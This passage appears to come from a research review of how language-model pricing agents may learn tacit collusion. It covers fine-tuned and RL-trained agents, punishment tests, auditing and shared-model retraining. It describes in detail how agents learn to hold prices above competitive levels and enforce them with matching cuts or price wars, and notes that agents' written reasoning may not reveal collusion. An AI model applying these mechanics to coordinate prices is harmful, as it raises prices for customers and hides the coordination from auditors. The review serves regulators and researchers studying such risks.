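Training changed how the agents played, but the rational agent had not fully learned to maximise its payoff. It always cooperated when moving first, although defecting would have been better in five of the six payoff sets, even with the expectations used in training. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened because the training examples they selected included many in which cooperating first was correct. If so, the agent copied a common answer instead of repeating the calculation. The test also limited replies to 20 characters, too few to write out the calculation.

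The rational agent made similar mistakes in games it had not trained on. In a trust game, it returned money to an investor 55 per cent of the time, although keeping everything would have earned it more. In an ultimatum game, it always rejected the most unequal offer, although accepting would have earned it 15 points instead of 10. Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, came closer to selfish play without this training.

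### Prices set by the rational and moral agents

Lu and colleagues also had the agents play the two-firm pricing game using the two wordings from Fish and colleagues. Each pairing played three 300-period runs with each wording. The table gives average prices over the last 20 periods, with the price index in brackets.

| Pair of agents | Profitability wording | Undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|
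| Two GPT-4o agents | 1.838 (0.81) | 1.528 (0.12) |
| Two rational agents | 1.726 (0.56) | 1.475 (0.00) |
| Two moral agents | 1.639 (0.37) | 1.436 (−0.08) |
| Rational agent facing a moral one | 1.656 (0.40) | 1.483 (0.02) |
| Moral agent facing a rational one | 1.683 (0.47) | 1.490 (0.04) |

The moral agents' low prices are surprising because, if "everyone" means the two firms, an agent with k = 1 should choose the price that earns the most when both firms charge it, which is the monopoly price of 1.925.

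For other values of k, the stable price in a single period is the same as for firms that think there is a probability k that their rival will match their choices. At k = 0.5 it is 1.711. The rational agent's price in a single period is the Nash price of 1.473. The moral agents should therefore charge more than the rational ones, but they charged less with both wordings.

Lu and colleagues consider the moral agents' low prices consistent with a preference for behaviour that everyone could adopt. This interpretation makes sense if "everyone" includes customers, who gain from low prices. But the formula includes only the two players' payoffs, and the training examples contained no customers. The agents may have learned a general idea of fairness from the examples, or just a different way of answering.

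Repeated play also makes the comparison less clear, because patient, selfish firms can sustain prices well above 1.473. A clearer test would be a single period against a rival that always charges 1.925. The rational agent should then charge 1.66 and the moral agent about 1.75.

The experiment also can't show whether the goals behind the examples caused all of the change. Both kinds of fine-tuned agent charged less than GPT-4o when they played copies of themselves, so some of the drop could come from training on worked calculations of any kind. A third agent trained on 400 unrelated calculations would test this. With only three runs per condition, chance could also explain the smaller differences. The 20 periods at the end of a run add little evidence, since prices in neighbouring periods are closely related.

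The wording of the prompt affected prices at least as much as fine-tuning did. Changing the wording moved the average price by 0.20 to 0.31 in markets with two agents of the same kind. Fine-tuning lowered the price by at most 0.20 with the profitability wording and 0.09 with the undercutting wording. A firm that fine-tunes its agent therefore still has to test the prompt it will use.

### Effects beyond the training examples

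Narrow training can change answers to seemingly unrelated questions. Lu and colleagues asked the agents about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger group of pedestrians. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rational agent's average willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives was 87.5 with a coworker as fellow passenger and 20 with a family member. The moral agent's averages were 67 and 66, close to GPT-4o's 71 and 66 before fine-tuning.

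Lu and colleagues attribute the rational agent's change to self-interest, but that does not easily explain why its willingness to buy a car that protects its passengers was 0 when it imagined riding with family. The average of 20 must come from answers of 100 in 40 sessions and 0 in the other 160, because the reported standard deviation of 40.1 is the largest possible with that average over 200 sessions.

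On standard safety tests, fine-tuned GPT-4o gave fewer stereotyped answers, refused fewer harmless requests and better resisted attempts to get around its safeguards. Its factual accuracy hardly changed. These tests also didn't include a model trained on unrelated examples for comparison, so the improvements may not come from training on the economic goals.

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on risky economic choices without any text that described the choices as risky. The models could then describe themselves as inclined to take risks. Training on choices can therefore change what a model reports about itself, but a self-description is weaker evidence of how the model would set prices than a test in a market.

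Training on human responses can also damage other skills. Huang and colleagues tested their models on multiple-choice questions from an international economics contest. Centaur answered 38 per cent correctly, compared with 66 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Two models from the Socrates family, trained by supervised fine-tuning on social-science data, got none right. Random guessing would have scored higher, so these models had probably stopped answering in a usable form. A pricing agent with the same problem might fail to return a valid price.

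### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning affects every conversation until the firm goes back to the original model, while examples in a prompt stop having a direct effect once the firm removes them. An auditor can read the examples in a prompt, but would have to test a fine-tuned model's behaviour because they can't read its weights in the same way.

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a written description of a rational or moral agent instead of fine-tuning it. With either description, it still cooperated often and responded little to changes in the payoffs. This supports fine-tuning over a short description, but they didn't put their worked examples in the prompt, so it's unclear whether those examples would have worked without fine-tuning.

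Language models given information in the prompt can sometimes predict people's choices as well as fine-tuned models. Da Pelo and colleagues' models came close to Centaur with only a description of the two-step task. Oh and Gobet describe GeCCo, a method in which a language model reads data in its prompt and writes a small program that predicts people's choices. These programs matched or beat Centaur, and researchers can read their rules.

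Fine-tuning does not guarantee that an agent will apply a lesson more widely. Most of Oh and Gobet's models lost their advantage in new experiments, and the rational agent failed to maximise its payoff in new games. Examples in a prompt can also have wide effects. Afonin and Andriianov found that examples from one narrow area led to bad behaviour in others.

To compare fine-tuning and prompting directly, researchers could fine-tune one agent on pricing records in which firms always charge 1.925 and put the same records in another agent's prompt. They would then tell both agents to maximise the current period's profit against a rival that always charges 1.925, and check whether each still copies that price instead of charging 1.66. Repeating the test after 100 periods in which undercutting was profitable would show which agent gives up the copied price sooner.

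## Reinforcement learning against a chosen rival

Fine-tuning on records trains an agent to copy prices that someone else chose, regardless of how much profit those prices earned. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from the profits of its own prices, which depend on how its rival responds.

If the training reward includes profits from later periods, an agent trained against a tit-for-tat rival should learn to keep its price high, because by cutting from 1.925 to 1.66 it loses more profit in the next period than it gains in the current one. If the reward includes only the current period's profit, or if the rival never responds, the agent should learn to cut its price.

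Tran and Yu trained small language models this way in the two-firm pricing game. Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Each session lasted 16 periods, and the prompt showed the last eight periods. Their main method, GRPO, runs eight sessions with the same random draws and compares each price's credit with the average across the eight sessions. If all eight sessions contain the same prices, no price beats the average, so the model has nothing to learn from.

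### Forcing a price cut

A trained agent's high price could be a habit, or it could depend on what its rival would do after a cut. Tran and Yu separate these possibilities in three steps:

1. Copy a running market, including both agents' histories and the random numbers that their models will use.
2. In the copy, force one firm to charge 10 per cent less for one period.
3. Let both markets continue for eight more periods and compare the rival's prices.

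When both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.63, the rival's response is 1 if it then matches the full cut and 0 if it stays at 1.81.

A firm that maximises only its current profit would lower its price by 29 to 44 per cent of a rival's cut, depending on the prices. A response counts as punishment if it is larger than this and the cut does not raise the profit of the firm that made it. For trained agents, Tran and Yu say that a pair enforces its high price only if the price index is at least 0.5 and the firm that cuts earns less profit over the nine periods than in the copy without the cut.

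The test detected punishment by agents that were known to punish. Q-learning programs responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large. Agents based on Qwen3-8B, told to charge 1.925 and to answer a cut by charging 1.473, responded with a cut 1.72 times as large. The initial cut lost money in both cases.

The same study's check, which multiplies all amounts of money by ten, can also reveal that an agent sets prices by habit. The Nash price becomes 14.73 and the monopoly price 19.25. An agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost charges 1.50 in the original market, a price index of 0.06, but 10.50 in the rescaled market, an index of −0.94. Passing the check is only weak evidence against habit, because an agent that mechanically charges twice its cost has an index of 1.17 in both markets.

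### What each rival taught the agent

Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B against a copy of itself, a tit-for-tat rival and a rival that often undercuts. Before training, the model charged far more than the monopoly price and earned 13 per cent of the Nash profit. The table shows the results when each trained agent later played a copy of itself, with profits given as multiples of the Nash profit. The last row gives the first of nine runs.

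| Rival in training | Usual price | Profit per firm | Response to a 10 per cent cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Undercutting rival | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the agent learned to set its price at 0.50 above its cost, which is close to the Nash price. It still added 0.50 when all amounts were ten times larger, and its profit fell to 11 per cent of the Nash level. It also ignored its rival's price cuts. The copy it trained against never undercut it in any regular way, so it had no reason to respond to its rival's price. An agent trained only on current profit learned almost the same markup, 0.47.

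Against tit-for-tat, the patient agent, which valued future profit, learned to keep its price high, while an agent trained only on current profit cut its price to about the Nash level. Against a copy of itself, the patient agent charged exactly twice its cost, but neither firm responded when the other cut its price, so either could profit by cutting. Because tit-for-tat never cuts first, the agent had learned to avoid being punished for its own cuts but had never had to punish a rival's.

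The undercutting rival was scripted to charge the monopoly price but, from the third period on, to cut it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half the periods. Only a costly price war could stop it. The agent instead learned to copy the rival's last price, which was profitable because it made the agent the cheaper firm when the rival raised its price again. For example, if the rival cut to 1.66 and then went back to 1.925, an agent that copied the 1.66 one period late earned 0.412 in that period.

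Tran and Yu found that this strategy for exploiting a rival can turn into enforcement when two copies of the agent meet. Each copies the other's price cuts, so a large cut loses money. Each also copies price rises in full, which suggests that it is following a number in its prompt rather than deliberately punishing the other.

The agents in the last two rows of the table charge the same price and earn almost the same profit, so an observer who saw only market data could not tell them apart. When one of each competed in the same market, both charged 2.00. When the agent trained against tit-for-tat cut its price, it lost 0.49 of a period's Nash profit because the other agent cut its price too. When the other agent cut its price first, it gained 0.40.

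### How strong the enforcement is

Seven of the nine agents trained against the undercutting rival kept prices high against their own copies. In the other two runs, prices fell to about cost or below. Only four of the seven pairs enforced the high prices. Two of those four passed the enforcement test narrowly, and in one of them a price cut was profitable when Tran and Yu repeated the test. The 95 per cent interval for the share of all nine runs with enforcement is 14 to 79 per cent.

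The verdict also depends on the length of the test, and a longer test could classify some pairs differently. A cut from 2.00 to 1.80 raises a firm's profit by 0.088. If its rival copies the cut a period later, while the firm returns to 2.00, the firm's profit is 0.097 below the usual level. If the firms keep alternating the low price in this way, the firm that cut first has five gains and four losses over nine periods, for a net gain of 0.20 of a Nash profit. In an endless game with a discount factor of 0.95, the same cut would lose 0.18 of a Nash profit.

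Small cuts from a price of 2.00 raise profit even if the rival follows. That price is above the monopoly price, so both firms earn more at 1.90. In the GRPO pairs that enforced high prices, cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable, but cuts of 20 per cent lost money.

How often the rival undercuts can change what the agent learns. When the scripted rival cut its price in 80 per cent of periods instead of half, the agent stopped charging high prices and charged the Nash price, although matching the cuts would have earned it 16 per cent more.

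Training also did not stop the agents from copying a price in the prompt. Tran and Yu gave nineteen trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B the same line they had given untrained models, which called 1.34 a "reference price". Sixteen opened at exactly 1.34 in at least 97 per cent of sessions, and twelve charged it in at least 90 per cent of all periods. At 1.34 each firm earns 0.164, about half of what it earns at 2.00. Untrained models had gained from copying this price, but most of the trained agents lost by it, so their behaviour is better evidence of imitation. They might still have read "reference price" as a hint about what to charge.

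### The price war that agents rarely tried

The undercutting rival stopped cheating for ten periods if the agent answered a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the rival's own price. Such a price war cost the agent 27 per cent of a period's Nash profit, but over a session, an agent that charged the monopoly price and answered cuts with price wars would have earned 5 per cent more than one that matched the cuts.

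None of the nine agents learned to answer a price cut with a price war. Each tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Training with PPO, which can keep learning when all sessions in a group give the same result, also led to matching the cut rather than to a war. Q-learning programs that tried every price learned the war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about 30 times as much experience.

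Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the agent's answers with the missing move, a price war, and updated the model as if it had chosen it itself. This partly resembles fine-tuning, because the experimenters supplied the example, but the example's effect on the model still depended on the profit that followed.

| What the experimenters added | Runs | Runs that learned to answer cuts with wars |
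|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| Wars after a rival's cut | 4 | 4 |
| The same wars, left out of the model's updates | 1 | 0 |
| The war price when the rival had not cut | 1 | 0 |
| Random prices after a rival's cut | 3 | 2 |

In the four successful runs, the agents responded to 30 to 58 per cent of price cuts by starting a price war. In the first of these runs, the agent faced 2.4 cuts per session instead of 6.8, and its profit rose from 1.30 to 1.40 times the Nash level. Training succeeded only when the examples appeared in the right situation and the model learned from their results. Agents trained only on current profit did not learn to start price wars even with these examples, because the benefit comes later.

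What the agents learned against the scripted rival often failed to carry over to other situations. All four agents charged about 2.00 against their own copies, and the scripted rival had never cut its price from that level. Only one agent responded to a 10 per cent cut from 2.00 with a price war. Two others started wars mainly after cuts from the monopoly price, and the fourth did so only early in a session, so a 10 per cent cut was profitable against all three. Wars could also start for no good reason. When the researchers forced wars in 3 per cent of answers instead of 10 per cent, one agent and its copy undercut each other until the price reached zero in 38 of 40 sessions.

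### Prompted models without this training

The forced cuts also help interpret the prices of prompt-only agents. Tran and Yu tested six open-weight models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. With prices in the usual currency, the models' average price indices ranged from 0.26 to 2.02, but none showed punishment that depended on having future profit as a goal. Qwen3-32B did respond to some cuts by lowering its price slightly more than a firm maximising current profit would. It did the same when its goal was current profit, so this was probably a default response rather than punishment.

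Two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, charged close to the Nash price when given the prompts from Fish et al. When the goal was current profit alone, so that punishing the rival could not help, gpt-oss-20b's price still moved by 0.21 for each unit change in its rival's last price, twice the figure for GPT-4 with the profitability wording.

GPT-5.2 was the exception, matching a rival's 10 per cent price cuts in full, when a firm maximising current profit would have matched only 37 per cent of each cut. Many of its written plans included a rule for matching cuts. But only two of its eight markets settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. Some prices were still falling when the runs ended after 100 periods.

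In one of the two cartel-like markets, Tran and Yu kept the record and the agents' notes but changed the goal to current profit. The response to a cut fell from full matching to 40 per cent, which is about what that goal requires. This version of the changed-goal test suggests that GPT-5.2 followed its goal rather than copying the rule in its notes, but the evidence is only four forced cuts in one market.

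### Keeping the same partner

In self-play, an agent's rival is a copy of itself, and the pairing never changes. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* separates these two factors by keeping the kind of rival the same and varying how long agents stay paired. Four agents trained in pairs that either stayed fixed or changed at random after each episode, which lasted 50 rounds on average.

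Each agent combined a 0.5-billion-parameter language model with a Q-learning table. In practice the table chose the price, so the main result concerns Q-learning more than language models. Fixed pairs earned more in all 20 matched comparisons. On average, their profits were 0.27 higher on the profit index (95 per cent interval 0.20 to 0.35), and their prices were 0.17 higher on the price index.

Prices rose by about as much when agents couldn't see their rival's price. In that case, fixed pairs charged 1.66 on average and changing pairs charged 1.58. These agents couldn't punish a price cut because they couldn't detect it, and a cut would usually have increased the profit of the agent that made it. One explanation is that agents in a fixed pair learn from the same sequence of prices. If both happen to charge high prices at the same time, both earn well and learn to favor high prices, without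 either reacting to the other. Further experiments only partly supported this explanation.

When agents could see the rival's price, the difference between fixed and changing pairs shrank during training and was no longer clear at the end. The forced-cut test was inconclusive for these agents. A third to a half of the apparent punishment was the response expected from a firm maximising current profit.

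The language model did not clearly show the effect when it set prices by itself. After reinforcement learning without the table, it charged close to the Nash price under either arrangement, much as Qwen3-0.6B did in self-play. The two arrangements differed by 0.06 on the profit index, based on only three blocks of runs.

The researchers also tested larger models that had not been trained on the game. Each agent received a record of its last 30 rounds that left out the rival's prices. Agents kept the same rival in one condition and changed rivals every round in the other. Keeping the same rival raised the profit index by 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-14B. Two models from other families showed no effect and charged high prices in both conditions.

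For Qwen2.5-7B, much of the effect came from which past rounds the agents read. Agents with changing partners normally read a mix of rounds against different rivals. When their older rounds came only from games with the current partner, their profit index rose from 0.04 to 0.25, closing about half the gap. At least with this model, a firm that pools records from several competitors may therefore get different prices than a firm that keeps them separate.

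### Meeting an unfamiliar rival

Agents trained together may earn less when paired with new rivals. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* found that the profit index of agents trained with fixed partners fell by 0.18 on average when they swapped rivals after training. The drop was 0.33 when agents could see their rival's price and 0.02 when they could not. The drop doesn't show that each agent had adapted to its particular partner, because facing any new rival might lower profits.

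*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* let agents adjust after meeting a rival. Its Q-learning programs first trained in pairs until their prices settled. Programs from the same pair later reached more than 80 per cent of the possible gain in profit. Programs from different pairs could earn less than the Nash profit if they didn't keep learning.

The study then treated deployment as a game in which each firm chooses a trained program and how quickly it adapts. In one equilibrium, the firms got about 70 per cent of the possible gain over 10,000 rounds. In another, where they chose at random among three options, they got about 50 per cent. Ten thousand rounds would take about three months if prices changed every 15 minutes.

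High prices no longer lasted when one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, because the lower-cost firm did better by competing. The study also found no evidence that the trained programs made credible threats, meaning threats of punishment that the punisher would have reason to carry out.

Another experiment with GPT5-mini comes close to the missing test in which an agent reads a record from another market. The agent first played one rival, then played a different one with the earlier prices still in its prompt but its notes removed. The table shows profits for agents that had the same advice but different records, averaged over matches against six selected strategies.

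| Advice in the prompt | Earlier record | Share of the possible gain in profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11 per cent |
| None | Play against a trained Q-learning program | 26 per cent |
| Predict the rival and respond as well as possible | Play against a copy of itself | 15 per cent |
| Predict the rival and respond as well as possible | Play against tit-for-tat | 37 per cent |

The records of play against the Q-learning program and tit-for-tat helped agents keep prices high. The agent with the tit-for-tat record could also raise prices again after a long period of competition by repeatedly trying a high price. Without a record, GPT5-mini charged the Nash price unless the game started at high prices.

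These differences are larger than the reported margins of error, so the earlier rival mattered even though the model's weights never changed. The experiment doesn't show how the records influenced the agents, which may have copied the high prices or learned that raising a price can persuade a rival to follow. The game was also limited to four prices and 50 rounds.

### How far the results extend to larger models

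The agents that Tran and Yu trained had at most 4 billion parameters, and some results varied even within that range. Qwen3-0.6B kept prices high after training against tit-for-tat in all three runs. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B also learned high prices against that rival, but when playing a copy of itself, each model slightly undercut the copy's price every period until both firms charged less than the Nash price.

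In all nine runs with other models, the agent learned to match the undercutting rival's price cuts, but it never learned the price war without help. When each agent played a copy of itself, only three of the nine enforced high prices. Qwen3-4B learned to fight price wars in all three runs that forced it into them, but against its copy, only one of those agents responded to a 10 per cent price cut with a war.

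Larger models might learn to match the rival's price cuts sooner because they already do so more often. Before any training, Qwen3-32B matched 15.6 per cent of them, compared with 0.1 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B. Larger models did not try the price war more often. Four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters tried it only twice in 31,543 answers.

The figure of four in nine may therefore not apply to a frontier model, and such a model might discover punishment even though the models in these studies did not. GPT-5.2 already matches price cuts without any training in the game, so reinforcement learning could strengthen that response from the start. None of the three studies trained a frontier model or used people as the training rivals. Before training a larger model, a firm could count how often the model already matches cuts or starts price wars against the intended rival. That count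 would show which responses training could reinforce, but not how the agent would treat a rival it had not trained against.

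## Predicting the behaviour of agents deployed in markets

A seller that deploys a pricing agent chooses its model, prompt and examples, but not its rivals. It might try to predict the agent's average price in a familiar market, the agent's response to a new rival, or the market price when several sellers use agents. An auditor who inspects one firm has much the same information. A regulator can ask every seller for its set-up, so it has a better chance of predicting the market price.

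The average price is the easiest of these to predict, because the seller can run many copies of the market and average the results. If the price index varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 25 runs has a standard error of 0.04. But the seller will deploy the agent in one market, where the index could easily be 0.3 above or below that average. The estimate also applies only to the wording and rival used in the test.

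Predicting how an agent will respond to a new rival requires testing it against several kinds of rival, including tests with forced price cuts. Two of Tran and Yu's agents both charged 2.00 but responded to cuts in opposite ways. The market price depends on all the sellers together. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, for instance, prices fell when the agents differed in patience or access to data.

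### The same model and goal at different prices

*How language model agents reshape price competition*, by Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, tests how much prices depend on the way a firm connects a model to its market. Most of the experiments use a market where two sellers offer identical products and all 1,000 customers buy from the cheaper one, as long as it charges no more than 0.36. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the customers. Each unit costs the seller 0.10.

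High prices are hard to sustain in this market. If both sellers charge 0.36, each earns 130, but a seller that undercuts the other by charging 0.347 takes every customer and earns 247. With prices in steps of 0.013, undercutting is profitable until both charge 0.126, so the competitive range is 0.100 to 0.126. After ten million periods, prices were in that range in 20 of the 21 possible pairings of six standard learning algorithms. A seventh algorithm, which favours prices it has rarely tried, kept prices near the ceiling when it played itself.

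The researchers then connected Gemini 3 Flash to the market in different ways. The two setups below used the same profit-oriented wording for the goal.

| | Direct agent | Summary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer | One price, every period | A probability for each of 21 prices, every 50 periods |
| Its record | The last 100 periods in full | Average sales and profit at each price |
| Rival's prices | Visible | Hidden |
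| Customers' share of the gains from trade | 15 per cent | 95 per cent |

The last row covers markets with two agents of the same kind. The gains from trade are 0.26 per unit (0.36 minus 0.10), so the shares imply average market prices of about 0.32 and 0.11. An auditor who knew only the model and its stated goal could not have told these markets apart.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues started with direct agents in the usual two-firm pricing game and changed one feature at a time. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level, and so did shortening the record. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the record roughly halved the price index. Doing both lowered it further, and the complete set of changes brought it down to 0.13. (One passage in the paper describes the competitive agents as seeing their rivals' prices, but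 the experiments hid them.)

Each condition had only five runs, and the runs varied widely, so the size of each effect is uncertain. The evidence is much better for the researchers' main conclusion, that an auditor has to examine more than the prompt and the underlying model. "Prompt" here has to mean the standing instructions, because the complete text sent to each agent shows that one got a summary and the other got raw prices. An auditor who read that text would still have to run the market to learn what effect the difference has.

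The agents' notes gave some indication of the difference. Phrases about the rival, such as avoiding a price war, appeared in 94 per cent of the direct agents' notes and 34 per cent of the notes of a similar summary agent that answered every 25 periods and had a neutrally worded goal. Bichler and colleagues treat the notes as behaviour to be checked against prices, and cite work in which agents' written reasoning did not reveal a collusive outcome.

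### Meeting other kinds of seller

The summary agent with the neutral wording priced competitively against a copy of itself. Against four standard learning algorithms, it earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting the algorithms while they were still experimenting with higher prices. A seller that had tested the agent only against its copy would have predicted almost no profit.

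The direct agent's price depended even more on its rival, though the evidence comes from single runs. One rival raised its price by a step after every sale and lowered it after every period without one. The direct agent matched that price from period 3, and both prices rose to the ceiling of 0.36 by period 21. Another rival used the direct agent's visible prices to work out what each possible price would have earned. It priced one or two steps below the direct agent and took 71 per cent of the profit. After about 200 periods the direct agent gave up its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

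A simple rule can imitate some agents well enough to help predict their behaviour. Bichler and colleagues wrote a rule for the neutral summary agent that keeps most of the last set of probabilities, favours prices that recently earned well, and gives less weight to prices above the current one. When they put this rule in the agent's place, its final average price differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average, about one and a half price steps. The errors of six other rules and baselines ranged from 0.033 to 0.074. However, the researchers fitted and tested the rule on games against the same kinds of rival, with different random draws, so they have not shown that it can predict the agent's response to an unfamiliar rival.

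The results for mixed and larger markets show why averaging the sellers' individual tendencies fails. In these runs, a summary agent answered every period, as the direct agent did.

| Sellers | Market price, last 100 periods |
|---|---|
| One direct, one summary, prices visible | 0.36 |
| One direct, one summary that cannot see its rival's price | 0.26 |
| Three sellers, mixing both kinds | 0.11 to 0.12 |
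| Three direct | 0.26 |
| Four direct | 0.36 |

One direct agent and one summary agent kept the price at the ceiling, but with a third seller the price fell to the competitive range. Among direct agents alone, the price was higher with four sellers than with three. Each market was run only once (the third row covers several markets), so these figures don't measure the effect of adding a seller. In the four-seller market, early attempts at a high price also failed, and the agents reached the ceiling only in period 74.

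In the first row, the direct agent charged 0.36 throughout the last 100 periods. The summary agent matched that price two-thirds of the time and charged one step less the rest of the time, which earned it 66 per cent of the profit. When the summary agent couldn't see the direct agent's price, it learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices, and its price moved in cycles below the direct agent's. Hiding prices lowered the market price here, but only to about twice the competitive level.

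Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with different rivals, records and ways of answering, and logging everything the agent saw and any human changes to its prices. They also want regulators to examine individual transactions, because a steady price and a repeating price cycle can have the same average. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) calls for certification before agents may make market decisions. Certification tests that used only one rival would have missed most of the variation described above.

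### One person among the agents

Some sellers will not use an agent. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) work out mathematically what happens when one seller goes back to setting prices by hand. In their model, N sellers have no costs and charge between 0 and 1, and the cheapest makes the sale. The AI agents begin in an equilibrium of the repeated game, which can keep the price at 1.

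The person follows a no-regret strategy. Regret is the extra profit that the best fixed price would have earned against the prices rivals actually charged. A strategy is no-regret if average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on. This condition is fairly weak, and a person can meet it by mostly charging the price that has worked best so far, with a little hedging.

Even so, it limits how high the others can keep the market price. Let c be the person's average profit. A fixed price p would have made the sale whenever every rival charged more than p. Since no fixed price can do better than c in the long run, rivals can all charge more than p in at most a share c/p of rounds. Adding up this limit over all prices from 0 to 1 gives

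average market price ≤ c × (1 + log(1/c))

In the original equilibrium, nobody could gain by switching strategy, so c can't exceed what the person's AI agent had been earning. If all sellers earned the same, each earned at most 1/N, and the limit becomes (1 + log N)/N.

| Sellers | Highest market price after one switches |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

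These are ceilings, and the price can fall to 0 with a harsh threat. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium that reaches the ceiling, so no lower ceiling holds in general. For any seller that had earned no more than the median, the price falls with N in the same way, up to a constant factor.

The result offers customers little protection when there are only two sellers, as in most of the experiments with language models. It gets stronger as more sellers switch to no-regret strategies. If M sellers use them, the price can be at most M/e^(M−1), whatever the others do. That is 0.74 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

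There are two exceptions. The first can occur when one seller charges slightly less than 1 and makes every sale, while the others charge 1 because they threaten one another. If the seller with the lower price hands its pricing to a person, that person can keep undercutting by one step, and the price stays near 1. The second occurs if the AI agents detect which seller has switched and settle on a new equilibrium, which can also keep the price near 1. Language-model agents read their rivals' recent prices, and the direct agent above needed only three periods to match a simple rule, so the second exception may well apply to them.

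Laboratory experiments have found both higher and lower prices in markets that mix humans and algorithms. Collina and colleagues cite two experiments in which wider use of pricing algorithms raised prices and one in which mixed markets had lower prices than all-human ones. Normann, Rulié and colleagues also found lower prices when people could delegate to an algorithm. A regulator cannot tell from these results how one human seller would affect a market of current language-model agents.

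### Shared data and shared errors

Sellers can also set similar prices because they make the same mistakes. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) study two firms that use algorithms to predict what kind of customer they face and offer a high or a low price. If both firms buy data from the same supplier, or build on the same model, they may make the same errors.

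For example, suppose a customer will pay only the low price, and each of two firms has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly offering the high one. If their errors are independent, the customer finds no acceptable offer 4 per cent of the time. If the firms use the same model on the same data and so make the same errors, this rises to 20 per cent, even though each firm is as accurate as before.

Jo and colleagues find that customers are worse off when firms' predictions are more correlated. They also find that when customers are more sensitive to price, firms have more reason to accept less accurate predictions in return for better coordination. A firm may therefore prefer to use its rival's data supplier even when another supplier would give it more accurate predictions.

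Firms' prices can rise together even if each firm uses only its own data. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026), each firm repeatedly estimates demand from its own prices and sales, ignores its rivals' prices, and charges the price that looks most profitable. If the firms begin by trying similar prices on the same side of the Nash price, their prices can end up above it, in some cases at the monopoly price.

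In the two-firm pricing game, if one firm raises its price from 1.473 to 1.573 and the other does not follow, its share of customers falls by about 10 percentage points. If both raise their prices, each loses about 1 point. A firm that ignores its rival will therefore underestimate how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone if the rival's price happens to move the same way. Baek and colleagues also found high prices in simulations based on a real market for rented flats. Firms in such a market do not punish each other, so forcing one to cut its price would not reveal a threat of retaliation.

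### A shared model retrained on its own results

Past prices become training examples when a provider trains a shared model on its customers' results. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers that ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price and always follow its advice. The table gives one seller's profit, where r is between 1 and 2.

| Own price | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
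|---|---|---|
| High | 2r | r |
| Low | 2 + r | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. With r = 1.5, sellers earn 3 each if both charge the high price and 2 each if both charge the low price, but each seller earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges.

Two numbers describe the language model. In each round it favours high prices with probability θ, its propensity, and low prices otherwise. Both sellers face the same tendency in that round. Each then separately receives advice that matches it with probability ρ, the output fidelity, which lies between 0.5 and 1. After a batch of rounds, the provider compares the average profit that followed high and low recommendations, and adjusts θ:

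new log-odds of θ = old log-odds + step size × (average profit after "high" − average profit after "low")

In practice the provider estimates this difference from the batch, correcting for how often the model recommends each price.

Let h be the chance that the rival charges the high price when a seller is advised to do so, and l the chance when the seller is advised to charge the low price. From the table, high advice earns r + r × h on average and low advice earns 2 + r × l. Retraining therefore makes high prices more likely when

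h − l > (2 − r)/r

The left side measures how strongly the two sellers' recommendations move together. For a model that starts evenly balanced, at θ = 0.5, it equals (2ρ − 1)². This gives Cao and Hu's condition for high prices to be able to last:

ρ > (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2

The threshold is 0.789 for r = 1.5. In a pricing game restricted to the prices 1.473 and 1.925, the same comparison gives about 0.81 for an evenly balanced model.

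For this game, (2 − r)/r also equals (T − R)/(T − P), the threshold that applied to players who believe their rival will make the same choice. Retraining gives a high recommendation credit for the rival's high price, as if one seller's high price caused the other's, although a seller that ignored the advice and charged less would earn more.

Below the threshold, θ falls to 0 and both sellers end up with low prices. Above it there are two stable outcomes, and if the batches are very large, the starting value of θ determines which one is reached. With r = 1.5 and ρ = 0.85, θ goes to 0 if it starts below 0.154 and to 0.846 if it starts above. At 0.846, both sellers charge the high price in 61 per cent of rounds and earn 2.74 on average. θ stops short of 1 because, when θ is high, a low recommendation is usually a stray one, and the seller who gets it earns 3.5 by undercutting a rival at the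 high price, which lowers θ. If ρ is 1, there are no stray recommendations and θ goes to 1.

With small batches, chance can push the model to the other outcome. Cao and Hu simulated 20 markets for each batch size, all starting at θ = 0.5 with the numbers above.

| Rounds in each batch | Markets that ended with high prices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 per cent |
| 4 | 70 per cent |
| 16 | 95 per cent |
| 64 | 100 per cent |

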